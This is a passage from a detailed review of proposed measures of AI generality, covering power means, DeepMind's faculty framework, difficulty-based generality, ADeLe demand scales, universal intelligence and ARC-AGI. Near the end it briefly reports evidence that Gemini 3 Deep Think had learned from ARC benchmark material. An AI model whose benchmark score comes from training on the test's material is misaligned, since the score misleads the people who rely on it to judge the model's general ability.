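Each mean fits a different view of generality. The arithmetic mean is right if each task requires one ability and all abilities are needed equally often, because it then equals the share of tasks the system can do. The geometric mean suits tasks that require all the abilities, where halving one reduces the result by the same proportion whichever one it is. This is close to process overlap theory, which multiplies a person's chances of meeting each of a question's demands.

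The harmonic mean suits a job done in stages. If the scores are speeds and the job has ten equal stages, the harmonic mean is the overall speed. In the first profile, the five slow stages take five sixths of the total time, so speeding up the fast ones could save at most one sixth. Using the lowest score treats general ability as no greater than the weakest single ability.

Real work includes tasks of all these kinds, and Fourati doesn't choose between them. The proposed score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 24%, where the arithmetic means are 27% and 58%. (Fourati's figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the one in the latest version of the definition.)

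GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes every mean with $p$ at or below zero equal zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 16%. If the replacement were 1% of full marks, the geometric mean would be 39%, and the overall score would be 36% instead of 24%. We can't determine from the battery which replacement is right, because its smallest step is a tenth of an ability.

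The score is also extremely sensitive to abilities near zero. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that is identical except that it scores 30% on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be 61%, three points higher than GPT-5's, but its score on the new measure would more than double, to about 55%.

Fourati cites two external benchmarks in support. Fourati's score of 24% for GPT-5 is closer than the arithmetic mean of 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. Fourati's score of 7% for GPT-4 is close to the 6% that GPT-4 scored on a set of hard reasoning problems. But these percentages have no common unit, and an easier set of puzzles would have favoured the arithmetic mean.

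Strict averages also depend on how finely we divide the abilities. When Fourati applied the geometric mean to the components of each ability, GPT-5's auditory score fell from 60% to almost nothing, because full marks for speech recognition could no longer offset its failures in rhythm and music. A deaf adult would score at or near zero for auditory processing, and therefore also on a geometric mean of all ten abilities, although deafness doesn't prevent general intelligence. Psychologists instead add up subtest results to get an IQ score, so a strong vocabulary can offset slow reactions.

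### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Google DeepMind proposed a different profile in March 2026, designed around a comparison with people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier efforts, including the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack solid human data. Burnell had led the first factor analysis of language models, but the new framework draws its list of abilities broadly from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science rather than relying on factor analysis of AI scores.

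The framework has ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The DeepMind researchers leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they recommend measuring it separately.

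Researchers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions and having an outside party check the tasks and results. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty. Unlike a score of 57% on a checklist, the resulting profile of percentiles would show directly how the system compares with people.

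The researchers describe several possible results, including a system above the human median on all ten faculties and one at the 99th percentile on all ten. Both standards are stricter than they may sound. If people's scores on the ten faculties followed a joint normal distribution and every pair correlated at 0.5, about the usual figure for human ability tests, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. (This equals the chance that a particular one of eleven independent draws from the same distribution is the smallest.) A machine that met the median standard would have a more even profile than most people.

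Percentiles don't show whether a task measures the same ability in people and machines. The DeepMind researchers list construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is said to measure, among their main sources of uncertainty. They also call their choice of faculties a hypothesis and say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

The two proposals differ most over tools. Hendrycks and colleagues think web search hides a model's unreliable recall, and feeding it very long documents hides its lack of lasting memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". The DeepMind researchers would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users never interact with the model on its own. They admit that under this approach a better harness makes a model seem more intelligent,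 and that testing memory for historical events is meaningless if the system has web access. For a system like GPT-5, the choice could affect all ten points for memory storage.

DeepMind's paper shows profiles only for three hypothetical systems, because many of the necessary tests did not exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 competition to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

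*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by zxsimon, one of the winners, describes Turn Bench, the winning entry for executive functions. Turn Bench consists of simple strategy games whose goals or rules can change halfway through. In one game, players either gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. A Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building.

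Five people tried the battle games in Turn Bench and all found them trivial, but five people fall far short of the representative sample the framework calls for. The developer also doubts that models have "cognitive abilities" in the human sense, and admits there is no evidence that success in these games carries over to practical work.

DeepMind launched another benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, in November 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that its 544 prompts test whether models can answer simple questions correctly every time. The benchmark addresses a concern in the framework, that a system can give very different results when it repeats a task, but it measures reliability and does not profile the ten faculties.

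### The NeuroCognition battery

A smaller project has results for both people and models. Haznitrama and colleagues, who also found a single factor in the benchmark scores of 156 models, adapted three psychological tests of particular mental functions. They gave text and image versions of the tests to ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

- **Raven's matrices** test abstract reasoning. The test-taker works out the rules behind a grid of figures and fills in the missing one.
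- **Spatial working memory** is a search for tokens hidden in boxes. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced for avoidable mistakes such as reopening a box already known to be empty. Someone who finds six of eight tokens and makes four such mistakes in 40 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675.
- **The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test** measures flexibility. The test-taker matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and the rule changes without warning after five correct matches in a row. A player who needs eight guesses to complete a rule scores 5/8 for it.

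On the text versions, the best models matched or exceeded people on all three tests. Most did worse with images. People did better with images on Raven's matrices. They solved about 81% of the picture puzzles, according to an earlier study, but only 43 to 44% of the text puzzles. The size of that gap is uncertain because the text figures come from nine people per format and the puzzles weren't the same.

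The memory test shows how adapting a test can change what it measures. A language model doesn't retain earlier moves by itself, so the researchers included the full record of moves with every request. The models then had to use the information but no longer had to remember it. Eleven people scored 0.90 on average without such a record and 0.98 with it, so most of the test's difficulty for them was in remembering. Several models scored near zero on the harder image version even with the record. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the images, although the text contained no new information. Its low score with images alone evidently came more from difficulty reading the display than from difficulty planning the search.

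Some results also varied between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easier image version of the memory test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three attempts, so a single attempt could have made it look much better or worse than its average.

More models reached the human range on the card-sorting test than on the other two. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same test as their example of "adaptation", and they gave GPT-5 no points for that component. But the two studies used different versions of the test and different scoring rules, and Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in a mode that adjusts its reasoning time automatically. A score in a profile can therefore depend on details that aren't clear from the name of the ability.

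Haznitrama and colleagues also compared the relative strengths and weaknesses of people and models. GPT-5's pattern had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the human one and Gemini 3 Pro's had 0.79, about the same as the typical agreement between two people (0.79). For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models tested, so models' strengths and weaknesses may become more like people's as the models become more capable, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

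## Can one system's generality be measured without comparing it with others?

A general factor describes a group of test-takers. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2003 that a factor found across test-takers need not describe any one of them. For example, faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes, because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Someone who had only compared typists with one another would wrongly conclude that a typist becomes more accurate by speeding up.

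The same gap matters for claims about a single AI system. Europe's AI Act refers to whether a model "displays significant generality", and the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft also referred to a single system. A strong general factor among a hundred models doesn't show that a particular one is general, because that model could still be a narrow specialist. The factor also depends on which other models are in the sample.

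### Why uneven scores are a poor measure

The obvious way to measure one system's generality on its own is to look at how much its scores vary from task to task. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, gives the example of one system that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 on four tasks and another that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6. The second system's scores follow the same pattern, doubled, but their variance is four times as large. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives both systems the same result, but this method fails on tests with an arbitrary zero point.

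The measure also fails when answers are scored only as right or wrong. The variance is then $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers, so it adds no information to the score. Two systems that each get 60% right have the same variance of 0.24, even if one fails the hardest questions and the other fails everything about geometry.

### A measure based on difficulty

In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues proposed a measure that starts from the difficulty of the tasks. We give every task a difficulty $h$ and plot the system's success rate, $\psi(h)$, at each level. Capability is the area under this curve:

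$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

A system that does everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has a capability of 5, in the same units as difficulty. The spread measures how far a curve departs from a sharp drop of this kind:

$$S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh \;-\; \Psi^2}$$

Generality is the inverse of the spread, $1/S$. When a system's success drops sharply at some difficulty, the average difficulty of the tasks it succeeds at is half its capability, which makes the spread zero. If the system fails some easy tasks and succeeds at harder ones instead, that average rises and so does the spread.

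Here are three invented systems that take tasks of difficulty 0 to 10:

| System | What it can do | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to 5, nothing beyond | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Half of the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | Nothing up to 5, everything from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

For B, the integral of $h\,\psi(h)$ is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25), or 5. If the tasks were evenly distributed over the ten levels, all three systems would score 50%, and a benchmark average could not tell them apart. A's generality is one divided by zero, which is infinite, so the researchers also use a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. With $q$ as the highest difficulty in the test, it works out as

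$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{S^2}{\Psi\,(q - \Psi)}$$

A is the most predictable of the three. If it solves one task, it also solves every easier one, so a user who knows a task's difficulty knows whether to trust A with it. B fails half of even the easiest tasks.

The measure can detect specialisation without a list of subjects. If B solved all the mathematics tasks and none of the language tasks, its flat curve would show that something was missing. But the curve would look the same if B were careless in every subject. The measure also covers only the tasks in the test, so a high value is evidence of breadth only if those tasks are broad. A chess program tested only on chess problems could score a perfect 1.

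### Results for people, animals and machines

The 2021 study applied the measure to many groups, mostly with one kind of task at a time. In one test, 496 people tried to collect as many dots as possible in each of 23 mazes. Their average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% scored below zero, which means they did relatively better on the harder mazes. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, so the group had no dominant general factor, but some individuals were very general.

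In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs completed series of letters. The people averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people. This was because they solved some difficult series but failed simple ones that followed a different kind of pattern.

The researchers also reanalysed a study in which people, macaques and six neural networks identified distorted pictures of objects. The people were the most capable and the most general. On the easiest pictures, the success rates of people and macaques always stayed above 60%, but no network's did. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 smells were much less general. Their curves were nearly flat, so the number of smells hardly predicted whether they would succeed.

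In one set of interactive learning tasks, the machines were more general than people. All the machines tested are older than today's chatbots, so the results help test the measure but tell us little about current AI.

### Who decides what is difficult?

The result depends heavily on the definition of difficulty. The researchers showed this with 419 programs that sorted 150 iris flowers into three species. They first defined a flower's difficulty as the share of the ten flowers most similar to it that belong to another species. By this definition, a neural network was the most capable program and a type of decision tree was the most general. They then defined difficulty as the number of tests a decision tree needed to classify the flower. This made a linear discriminant the most capable and a support vector machine the most general.

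If we shuffled the difficulty labels on A's tasks at random, A would still solve the same tasks, but it would now solve about half of them at every difficulty level, and its generality would fall from 1 to 0. Low generality can therefore mean either that the system is specialised or that the difficulty labels don't suit it.

Any comparison of generality between people and AI depends on whose difficulty scale it uses. In the study by Zeinfeld and colleagues, how hard a chemistry question was for students barely predicted how hard it was for chatbots. Those chatbots would look far less general than the students on a scale of human difficulty, and the reverse would be true on a scale of chatbot difficulty. METR's time horizon has the same problem, because the time a task takes people explains only part of how hard it is for a model. The steepness of METR's curve, which the headline figure leaves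 out, is close to what the 2021 study calls generality.

One solution is to derive difficulty from the task itself. For the letter series, the researchers calculated difficulty from the length of the shortest program that generates a series and the time the program takes to run. This measure predicted fairly well what people found hard, but few tasks have such a formula. Researchers can also call a task difficult when most other systems fail it, but then the measure again depends on a population of systems.

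Another option is to measure against one fixed system instead of a whole population. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) does this by requiring a reference language model to certify each question. Of the 107 valid questions it started with, Qwen3-14B certified 51, while the smaller Qwen3-8B certified only 32, partly because it could not handle the complex ones. The scale therefore still depends on which reference model the designers choose.

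### Do abler systems become less general?

Spearman compared test-takers of normal and low ability and found that the average correlation between tests was 0.47 in the normal group and 0.78 in the low group. The claim that *g* explains less of the differences among abler people became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns, and psychologists still dispute it. One explanation for the pattern is that a weakness in some central process holds back everything a person does, while people without that weakness can differ in their particular strengths.

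One of the objections Hernández-Orallo reviews is that abler people may find the tests so easy that they don't need general intelligence to solve them. When two psychologists gave harder problems to the abler group and easier ones to the less able group, the law disappeared, and the abler group even had higher correlations. Arthur Jensen pointed out that abler groups usually vary less in ability, which leaves less variation for *g* to explain.

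Jensen's point can account for Spearman's figures without any change in how the mind works. Suppose all tests have the same loading and *g* explains 78% of the variance in the low group, which gives correlations of 0.78. The other 22% is specific to each test. If the standard deviation of *g* is half as large in the normal group, its variance is a quarter as large, and the correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.78 \times 0.25}{0.78 \times 0.25 + 0.22} = 0.47$$

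This doesn't prove that Spearman's groups differed in this way, but it shows that a lower correlation alone is weak evidence for the law.

Hernández-Orallo looked for the law among 23 programs entered in a 2015 video-game competition, which was meant to encourage general players and used games that were new to the programs. Each of the 49 games had five levels, which gave 245 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, so a program that did well on one task was only slightly more likely to do well on another. The correlations were not clearly higher or lower among the better programs. They showed some signs of rising when the better programs faced only the harder tasks, but most of these trends were not statistically significant.

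A second experiment used 400 randomly generated programs in 256 tiny artificial worlds. Each world was a row of cells containing 0s and 1s, and a program earned rewards for being surrounded by 1s. Although the programs were random, their scores had an average correlation of 0.125. A program that wrote 1s everywhere did fairly well in most worlds. In a modified version, half of the worlds rewarded 0s instead and the programs could see their rewards. With a new set of 256 programs, the correlation was only 0.004. Part of a positive manifold can thus come from a single trick that works on most of the tests, which is a good reason for caution about benchmarks that share a format.

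The 2021 study tested a related idea, that more capable individuals are less general. Spearman's law differs slightly because it concerns correlations across a group. The correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 for the people who completed letter series. It was clearly negative only for the flower-sorting programs, and only under one of the two definitions of difficulty. Neither study supports the idea that AI must become less general as it improves, and Krakauer's finding of a falling general factor came from very few models.

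### Rating what each task demands

A single difficulty scale can't show why a task is difficult, so some of the same researchers helped develop ADeLe, which rates each task on 18 scales. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues described it in a March 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published the final version in 2026, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

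Eleven scales concern mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five concern fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person, since a model may remember a familiar question or make a mistake during a long one. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", and a written guide describes every level with three examples. A classic puzzle about what someone falsely believes might get a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for working with quantities.

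Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o apply these guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. They then tested 15 language models on the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they used only the questions that demanded at least as much on that scale as on any other. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

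For example, Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the questions on knowledge of the natural sciences correctly, and its ability in that area is 4.3. If we repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its average score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3. Other models' results don't affect its ability either. This is a clear advantage over factor analysis and ordinary benchmark scores.

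A model's 18 abilities form a profile that can be compared with the demands of a new task. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. In the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason before answering were better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested the last of these.

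The ratings also showed that some benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning relied heavily on many other abilities. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time contained almost no hard questions.

### How well do the ratings predict success?

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each language model to predict whether the model would get a question right. The program used the 18 ratings and the chance of guessing the answer. They compared it with a language model they had trained to make the same predictions from the question's text, and with a simpler program that averaged numerical representations of the words.

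The table gives the chance that a method assigns a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

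The ratings have no advantage on familiar tasks, but they predict success more accurately on new ones, which matters more to someone deciding where to use a model. On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about four percentage points on average.

However, the accuracy fell most for models that reason before answering. For OpenAI's o1, it dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The strongest models today reason before answering, so the lower figures are probably more relevant. The predictions also come from a program trained on thousands of a model's earlier answers, so although they show that the ratings contain useful information, they don't directly test the ability profile.

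### Objections to the demand scales

The most obvious worry is that an AI model, GPT-4o, did the rating. The researchers checked it against five people, who each rated a sample of the questions and then settled on consensus ratings. On an index where 0.7 usually counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, and the five people's agreement with one another averaged 0.83. This is reassuring, but five people are a small panel, and people and GPT-4o may share mistaken ideas about what makes a question hard for a machine.

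GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models in the test, and its successes were the easiest to predict. That may be a coincidence, since Llama 3.1 405B came close, but GPT-4o's difficulty ratings could also fit its own weaknesses better than those of other models. Repeating the ratings with unrelated models would help settle this. The best evidence so far that the ratings are meaningful is that they predict success for models from several developers.

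The scale is also weak at the top. Zhou and colleagues had few good questions at level 5 or above, and their best models still solved many of them, so some models have abilities above 5. To fit the curves, the researchers assumed that every model's success falls to zero at level 20, and gave this assumed point half of the total weight. Ability estimates near the top therefore depend partly on that assumption. The researchers propose adding levels above 5 without changing the old ones. Measuring the models of late 2026 would require these new levels.

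The scales also cover only text. The ADeLe Team describe the method as a way to link performance to a model's strengths and weaknesses. To turn the resulting profile into a measure of generality, someone would still have to decide how even the 18 abilities must be, and whether a 4 in logic is equivalent to a 4 in social science.

### Failures on easy tasks

A perfectly general system never fails a task well below its limit. Many capability tests leave out such tasks because nearly every system passes them, so those tests reveal little about whether today's strongest models are general in this sense. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a DeepMind benchmark of easy questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

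The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The best of them reached 92.4%, and Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that it was not one of Google's own models. Some smaller models did much worse. Of the 12 that the researchers singled out, the least consistent was reliably right on only 18.6% of the groups of related questions, although all 12 could solve nearly every group at least some of the time.

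The drop from about 97% to 86% isn't evidence of a separate weakness, because four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time. But it shows how much a small error rate matters to someone who needs every answer to be correct. The 2021 measure is also sensitive to such errors. A system that solves 97% of tasks at every level up to 10, and none beyond, has a capability of 9.7 and a spread of 1.7. Without these errors, its spread would be 0.

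These results exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts and the failure would seem absurd to people. The exam is therefore good for finding weaknesses but unsuitable for estimating the easy end of a model's difficulty curve. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. This suggests that much of the remaining unevenness is a specific weakness in visual perception, at least for the kinds of question in this test.

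### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence in AI and evaluate generality instead. They observe that users don't reliably prefer the models that score higher on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, and that those models don't reliably do better on practical tasks such as extracting information from text.

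They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a system should do well on a wide range of tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that produces the success. They accept only the first. To show the problem with the second, they imagine an engineer who builds a sports robot around handball and badminton and then finds that it can't play polo. Against the third, they argue that scores can correlate because tasks overlap in what they require, much as Thomson argued about people. If so, we don't need a hidden intelligence to explain the correlations.

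They give convincing reasons not to treat a test score as proof of a hidden property, but their claim that a latent variable adds nothing to evaluation is weaker. Zhu's predictions of hidden benchmark scores showed that a general score can be useful even if it doesn't correspond to anything real inside the model.

Dhar and colleagues also define generality in two incompatible ways. They first define it as average performance over a range of tasks, which would make systems A, B and C equally general. They then point out that an average hides important differences, and switch to the inverse of a spread. But their formula for the spread is not the one from 2021, although they cite it as their source:

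$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system succeeds at. With this formula, A has a spread of 3.2 instead of 0. C, which fails every easy task and solves every hard one, also has a spread of 3.2, so it counts as equally general. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and no others has a spread of 0.3, and would count as more than ten times as general as A. The 2021 formula avoids both problems, and the general argument doesn't depend on the faulty formula.

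Their proposal still requires someone to choose the tasks. They show that averaging over four times as many tasks halves the estimate's error. This holds only if the tasks are a random sample from the range that matters. They ask for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks" but don't specify what it should represent.

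## Can generality be measured by how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks?

An average score over a diverse sample of tasks can still mislead, because a developer can train a system for any task on a known list. Some researchers therefore look for generality in the ability to learn, which a test of existing skills can miss. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, illustrates the problem with chess. A person who plays well must have learned the game, and could presumably have learned many other things in the same way. A chess program, however, may owe its skill entirely to its programmers or to a vast number of practice games. Chollet argues that developers can give a system any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Such skill shows little about how the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for.

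### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious measure of this kind covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed many definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that reflects how well the agent is doing. Nobody explains the goal, so the agent has to work it out from the rewards. Its universal intelligence is

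$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward we expect the agent to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
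- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. We continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

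Two small games adapted from their paper show how the weights work. In the alternating game, an agent presses one of two buttons and earns $2^{-k}$ in round $k$ if it pressed the other button in the previous round. An agent that always switches earns 0.5 in total, and one that never switches earns nothing. In the slide game, an agent at the bottom of a slide can rest, which earns $2^{-(k+4)}$ in round $k$, or climb, which earns nothing. After climbing, it slides down in the next round and earns $2^{-k}$ for that round. Always resting earns about 0.06 in total, and climbing at every opportunity earns 0.33.

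Suppose agent P keeps track of its past actions but considers only the next reward, so it alternates in the first game and rests in the second. Agent Q plans ahead but ignores its past actions, so it climbs the slide but keeps pressing the same button. If one game's program is three bits longer than the other's, that game has an eighth of the weight. The totals below give the simpler game a weight of 1:

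| Agent | Alternating game | Slide game | Total if the slide program is longer | Total if the alternating program is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Q | 0 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

A narrow specialist does badly when it is scored over all environments. Legg and Hutter argue that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is a single and rather complex environment and Deep Blue would fail in almost all the others. A simple program that records which actions have been rewarded, and usually repeats them, would score higher. A system's universal intelligence, like its score on the measures based on difficulty, doesn't depend on how other systems perform.

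### Objections to universal intelligence

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and present their formula as a definition, not a test. They suggest that testers could estimate an agent's score from a sample of randomly generated environments.

A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or formally on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Changing the reference machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. That hardly matters for a very long string of data, but shifting each game's complexity by a few bits was enough to reverse the ranking of P and Q. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems as long as the reference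 machine was simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as we like to the maximum. For the agent that does nothing, we can use an environment that behaves normally until the agent does something, then gives zero reward forever. We choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it dominates the sum. An agent that is optimal on one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

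These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But nobody has found an accepted way to identify a natural one. We could require the machine to be simple to simulate on another machine, but then we would have to choose that machine.

Simple environments also may not deserve most of the weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the definition's appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. If people scored low, the measure would be a poor fit for definitions of AGI that use human ability as the standard.

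### The "anytime" test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn the definition into a practical test for people, animals and machines of any speed. They call it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

They replaced $K$ with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. They also used only environments that respond immediately and separate good agents from bad ones, which rules out any environment that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. The test adapts to the examinee's level, so neither weak nor strong examinees spend long on environments that reveal little about their ability. It also gives complex environments more weight than the original definition did.

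The choice of environments still determines what the test measures. For example, if an agent's actions affect only its rewards and not what it observes next, the test measures the ability to predict sequences but not the ability to plan. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say their test measures general intelligence if "unbiased" universal machines generate the environments. Leike and Hutter later showed how hard it is to define "unbiased".

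### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has practised. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20 million. They would get the same score on a test of their final skill, but by this definition the first system is far more intelligent.

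To express how far a task differs from practice, Chollet defines its generalisation difficulty as

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{solution} \mid \text{practice solution})}{H(\text{solution})}$$

Here $H(\text{solution})$ is the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces this solution from the simplest program that performed perfectly during practice. If the solution is 1,000 bits long and getting there from the practice solution takes 50 bits, the generalisation difficulty is 0.05, and the system has learned nearly everything it needs from practice. If getting there takes 900 bits, the difficulty is 0.9.

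Because this definition also uses shortest programs, nobody can calculate it exactly. It differs from universal intelligence mainly in scope. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure with no special place for people, whereas Chollet lets the evaluator decide how much each task is worth and recommends human tasks as the standard for general AI. His definition is therefore openly subjective, which seems more honest than hiding the same choice in a reference machine. Chollet doesn't present it as the only valid definition.

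*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Legg and Hutter discuss a young child, who adapts quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. If only the speed of learning counts, the child could be more intelligent than the adult.

### From static puzzles to games

Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. To put people and machines on a similar footing, the puzzles assume only "core knowledge", meaning things psychologists think people are born with or learn very early, such as some basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. Every puzzle has its own rule, so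 memorising old answers shouldn't help.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes how the first two versions of the benchmark lost their value. In 2020, the winner of a competition on ARC-AGI-1 solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models made little progress until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The winning score in its competition rose from 24% that year to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

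By early 2026, ARC Prize believed that its puzzles were no longer new to the best models. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had clearly learned from ARC material, but this is weaker evidence that practice explains its score, since the code also appears in public puzzles that might be in any model's training data.

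The static puzzle format also had limits. Test-takers receive all the relevant information and know what counts as an answer, but learning in an unfamiliar situation often requires finding out both.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click a cell. Nobody explains the rules, the controls or the goal. An easy first level introduces the game, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols.

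ARC Prize keeps 110 games private and publishes 25 as a demonstration. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar.

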